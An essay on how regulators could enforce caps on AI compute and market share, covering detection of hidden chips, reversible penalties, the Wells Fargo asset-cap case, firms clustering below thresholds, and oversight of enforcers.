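Unlike a marketplace, an outside regulator has no ledger of every transaction, so it has to work out what a company holds from evidence the company partly controls. It then has to choose a penalty it is willing to carry out.

### Finding hidden chips

Suppose a law limits each AI developer to 100,000 H100s, and one developer uses 130,000. It owns 90,000 in a known data centre, rents 25,000 from a cloud company, and has bought 15,000 through resellers and put them in an unmarked warehouse.

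The regulator would start with the developer's own report. Only the developer can easily say how its chips are divided between research and customers, but a dishonest report could leave out 40,000 of them. EU law already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute reaches the 10²⁵ threshold or is certain to. The United States had a similar requirement at 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked the order that created it in January 2025. Under SB 27, independent checks of developers' reports would start only in October 2028.

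The cloud company's records would show the 25,000 rented chips. The company bills by the hour, so it knows how many chips each customer used and for how long. From this, a regulator can calculate the most a customer could have computed. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 25,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. But a cloud company generally can't read its customers' code, so it may not know what the operations were for. A developer that rents from three providers through three subsidiaries will also look like three smaller customers. Cloud companies already keep these records, but using them to enforce a cap is still a proposal.

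To find the other 15,000 chips, a regulator could compare the developer's report with chip makers' sales. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. They expect that even secret government projects bought chips through traceable channels at some point. But sales records don't show who has a chip after it is resold, and smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. No government is known to keep a register of who holds every AI chip.

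Location checks could keep such a register up to date. A chip signs a message with a secret key and sends it to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone has copied the key into another machine. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks on exported chips. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of existing chips could refuse the necessary update, so they suggest bundling it with security patches.

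The warehouse's electricity use might reveal its hidden chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 15,000 need about 10.5 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues consider power monitoring useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but not clusters of 1,000. The developer could therefore spread its chips over 15 sites, each using no more power than many factories. Large industrial plants can also hide data centres, and inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted them. Power monitoring also can't distinguish research from work for customers, so it would not help enforce SB 27's research cap. Researchers at Epoch AI already track large data centres with satellite images, but no government is known to enforce a compute limit this way.

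Inspectors can count the chips in a building and, with access to the code, check what the chips are doing. But they first have to know which building to enter, and the developer may worry that inspectors will leak its trade secrets. American export officials visit some foreign buyers to check that goods are still where they should be. Routine inspection of training runs exists only in proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty.

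A cooling engineer or a chip reseller may know about the warehouse even if no satellite has spotted it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters as small as 16 chips. But a regulator can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and a lack of reports doesn't show that a company is complying. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but the law doesn't include a compute cap.

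The draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Its timetable for finding chips roughly matches the time a cluster of each size would need to exceed that limit.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

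Operators of the largest clusters could break the ban in less than a day, so Scher and colleagues want governments to be monitoring every cluster of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect.

### Penalties that can be reversed

Many measures of size are only estimates, so a regulator may also accuse a company that has done nothing wrong. The regulator could undo more of the damage from some responses to a suspected breach than from others.

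| Response | If the measurement was wrong | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The regulator can withdraw it | Almost none |
| Freeze on growth | The regulator can lift it, but the lost growth may not return | Some have to go elsewhere |
| Rising charges | The regulator can refund them with interest | Prices may rise |
| Loss of votes | The holder can vote next time, but past decisions may stand | Usually none |
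| Forced sale | Very hard to undo, because someone else now owns the business | They move to a new owner |
| Shutdown | The service can restart if its chips and models still exist | They lose the service |

Suppose the regulator's estimates of market share have a standard error of three percentage points. An operator with a true share of 28% would then appear to exceed a 30% cap about a quarter of the time. If the regulator issues only a warning until a second, independent estimate confirms the breach, it wrongly penalises this operator about 6% of the time. It still penalises an operator with a true share of 33% about 71% of the time. A second estimate made with the same method would not help much, because it would probably contain the same error.

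A regulator can also choose milder versions of the harsher penalties. It could hold charges in a separate account until an appeal ends. Texas lets a power company lease out capacity above its cap, and a regulator could similarly order a developer to lease out its surplus chips rather than sell them. The developer would get the chips back when the lease ended, but they might be out of date by then.

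### Seven years at $1.95 trillion

In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in total assets. Employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' permission, and further abuses had emerged in the bank's car-loan and mortgage businesses. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Fed said the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks. The limit was a punishment for misconduct rather than a structural cap, but it raised the same problems of measurement and enforcement.

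The bank consented to the order, which every director had to sign, and agreed to replace four directors by the end of the year. It had 60 days to submit plans to improve board oversight and risk control, according to Wells Fargo (2018). To have the cap removed, it had to carry out those plans and pass an independent review.

Wells Fargo told its investors that the cap applied to the daily average of its total consolidated assets over two quarters. The bank could average $2 trillion in one quarter if it had averaged $1.9 trillion in the quarter before. Consolidated assets include those of subsidiaries, so the bank could not avoid the cap by moving loans to another company it owned.

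The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, but it had to choose which to give up. Deposits add to a bank's assets because the bank holds the money as cash, lends it or invests it. In the first quarter of 2018, the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in direct response to the cap, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. It kept household deposits and the money companies use for payroll, which tend to cost a bank less in interest. By the end of 2019, it had also reduced its cash and expanded its reverse repo business (short-term loans secured by bonds) (*How the Fed’s asset cap changed Wells Fargo*).

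Wells Fargo later sold several businesses, including its asset management arm for $2.1 billion and a $10 billion portfolio of student loans. In American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, chief executive Charlie Scharf says the sales were part of a long-term strategy and happened to help with the cap.

The Fed relaxed the cap once. In April 2020, it stopped counting loans made to small businesses under two pandemic programmes, according to Dodd Frank Update. The exception met an urgent need without giving the bank more room for its ordinary business.

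Wells Fargo initially expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). By August 2020, Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) put the total lost profit at about $4 billion. That estimate assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its peers, which seems optimistic for a bank recovering from a scandal. Other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

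Wells Fargo lost 2.2% of all American bank deposits because of its asset cap, according to a study co-written by Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia (Muccigrosso, 2025, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*). Vij said many of these deposits went to regional banks. This spread deposits among more banks but may also have moved some risk to smaller ones. Large corporate deposits often exceed the insured limit, so their owners have more reason to withdraw them when a bank looks weak.

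In 2018, the bank's chief executive hoped to satisfy the Fed by that September. The Fed removed the cap almost seven years later, on 30 May 2025, and announced the decision on 3 June. According to Federal Reserve (2025), the bank had met all the conditions for removal. The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review. By the end of 2025, the bank had $2.15 trillion in assets and was growing faster than any of the other seven largest American banks (*Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*), which suggests that the cap had been holding it back. It is harder to tell whether the cap also improved the bank's conduct, because the order combined it with new directors, new plans and outside reviews.

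The cap held partly because it started at the bank's existing size, so nobody had to lose an account on the first day. India's postponed cap on payment apps would require the leading app to give up a third of its share. The Fed could also rely on financial records that banks already have to keep and report. Perhaps most importantly, the cap had no end date, so every delay hurt the bank, whereas each delay in India has helped the apps over the limit.

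A similar freeze on an AI developer's compute would probably have to be much shorter. If a rival of the same size doubled its compute every year, the frozen developer would have half as much compute as the rival after one year and less than 1% as much after seven.

### Staying just below the line

French employers with 50 or more workers must set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter rules on large-scale dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this threshold to estimate what such duties cost.

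The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but French records from 1995 to 2007 show unusually many firms just below 50 workers and unusually few just above. The researchers compared this pattern with an economic model in which better managers run larger firms. In the model, a firm that would hire 55 workers without the duties may do better to stop at 49 with them, while one that would hire 200 pays the cost and keeps growing. More firms stop at 49 when the duties are more expensive, so the researchers could estimate the cost from the excess of firms just below 50 and the shortage just above.

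They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms. For a firm with 50 workers who each cost €40,000 a year, that is €46,000. The estimated loss to the whole economy was larger, at 3.4% of GDP, because wages in France don't fall easily, so the duties led to unemployment. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP.

Later work suggests that some of the small firms were larger than they reported. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared sources of data and found that the bulge was much weaker in payroll records than in the sizes firms declared for tax. Many firms had apparently under-reported their staff instead of hiring fewer people. That would make the economic loss smaller than the original estimate, but it would also make a cap harder to enforce, because an operator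 that reports 29.9% of a market may have limited its growth or may have chosen a way of counting that keeps it under the cap.

American banks also respond to thresholds. In 2019 regulators replaced a single $50 billion asset threshold for large banks with several categories. Fewer banks then clustered just below $50 billion, and clusters appeared below the new thresholds of $100 billion and $250 billion. Because the clusters moved with the thresholds, the rules are a much more likely cause than anything special about those sizes.

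Chip makers have designed products to fit just below compute thresholds. In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second. Nvidia then produced the A800, a version of its A100 limited to 400 gigabytes a second. After the United States tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia released a slower version of a gaming chip that scored just under the new performance limit.

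Evidence that developers size their models in this way is much weaker. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10²⁶ operations, the number in SB 53, but that is also a round number, and the company would gain little from keeping most of its models within it if even one was larger. Too few developers publish their compute to check for a bulge like the one in France.

### Who enforces, and who watches them

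The Fed set Wells Fargo's cap, checked the bank's progress and decided when to lift it. A regulator with all three jobs can act quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being too harsh or too lenient. American Banker reports that the details of such orders are confidential, so in 2023 nobody outside the Fed and the bank knew how close the bank was to having the cap lifted. David Zaring, a law professor, called the process "problematically untransparent". He also warned that regulators could at any time accuse any bank of poor risk management, the charge behind the cap.

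The Fed came under pressure from both sides. The banking industry's trade group asked it to publish more about the bank's progress or remove the cap. Senator Elizabeth Warren persuaded it to promise to share some information from the outside review. After reports that the bank was asking for the cap to be lifted, Warren (2024) wrote to the Fed of her "deep concern". An AI regulator would be even more exposed to such pressure if, like the Fed, it kept its reasons secret while a handful of companies knew far more about their models than its staff did.

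Companies can also lobby over where the line is. *The Trouble With Bright Lines*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that firms try to move, preserve or evade any threshold that a legislature sets. It favors gradual bands of supervision and thresholds that rise automatically. One of its examples is an American limit on debit-card fees for larger banks, which covered about 80 banks when it became law and now covers about 130. Automatic adjustment leaves less to lobby about each year, but companies would still lobby over the formula.

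SB 27 would divide these powers between a state office, the attorney general and the courts. A court has to hear the company's side, and the company can appeal. These steps make abuse harder, but they also take time, and a developer could finish several training runs before a final judgment. A temporary court order to stop growing, followed by a quick hearing, might be a reasonable compromise.

A marketplace that enforces a cap in its own code doesn't have to wait for a court. But a mistake in the code could overcharge or exclude an operator, and someone other than the marketplace would then need to hear the operator's appeal.

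An international body's most powerful members may be the ones that break its rules. The council in MIRI's draft treaty could hardly punish the United States or China, since each would have a veto, so each country would have to rely on its own intelligence and threats. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might fail, just as sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the non-proliferation treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. That would make cheating riskier, but a false alarm could destroy an enormous investment, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

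Scher and colleagues concede that a government could also use centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers for authoritarian purposes at home. They consider uncontrolled superintelligence the greater threat to freedom, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. Those safeguards would probably be weakest in the countries where governments are most likely to abuse these powers.

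### Services that millions already use

A penalty deters a company only if it believes the regulator will use it. Shutting down an agent that handles shopping and email for 50 million people would harm all of them immediately, while the benefit of a less concentrated market would arrive slowly. The operator knows this and may reasonably expect another extension. The threat becomes less believable as the operator grows, so a regulator has good reason to act before the operator reaches the cap.

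Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching trends as well as thresholds to detect a patchwork AGI, and the same approach would help enforce a cap. An operator that grows from 10% to 20% of a market in six months could reach 40% in another six, well before a regulator that began investigating at 30% had finished.

If the operator is already too large, a freeze like the one at Wells Fargo does less harm than a shutdown, but it can still hurt customers. During the pandemic the bank struggled to meet corporate clients' demand for financing and had to turn away some deposits. A frozen AI operator would likewise have to ration its service when customers gave their agents more work. It would probably cut free users first, since they use compute and bring in little money.

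A regulator can make stronger penalties more believable by preparing for them. Large American banks have to write plans, known as living wills, for their own orderly failure. A regulator could similarly require an operator approaching a cap to keep its customers' histories in a form that competitors can read, and to name other operators that could take over those customers' work. The operator would also have to identify enough spare compute to run the agents, which may be hard to find if it already holds a large part of the supply.
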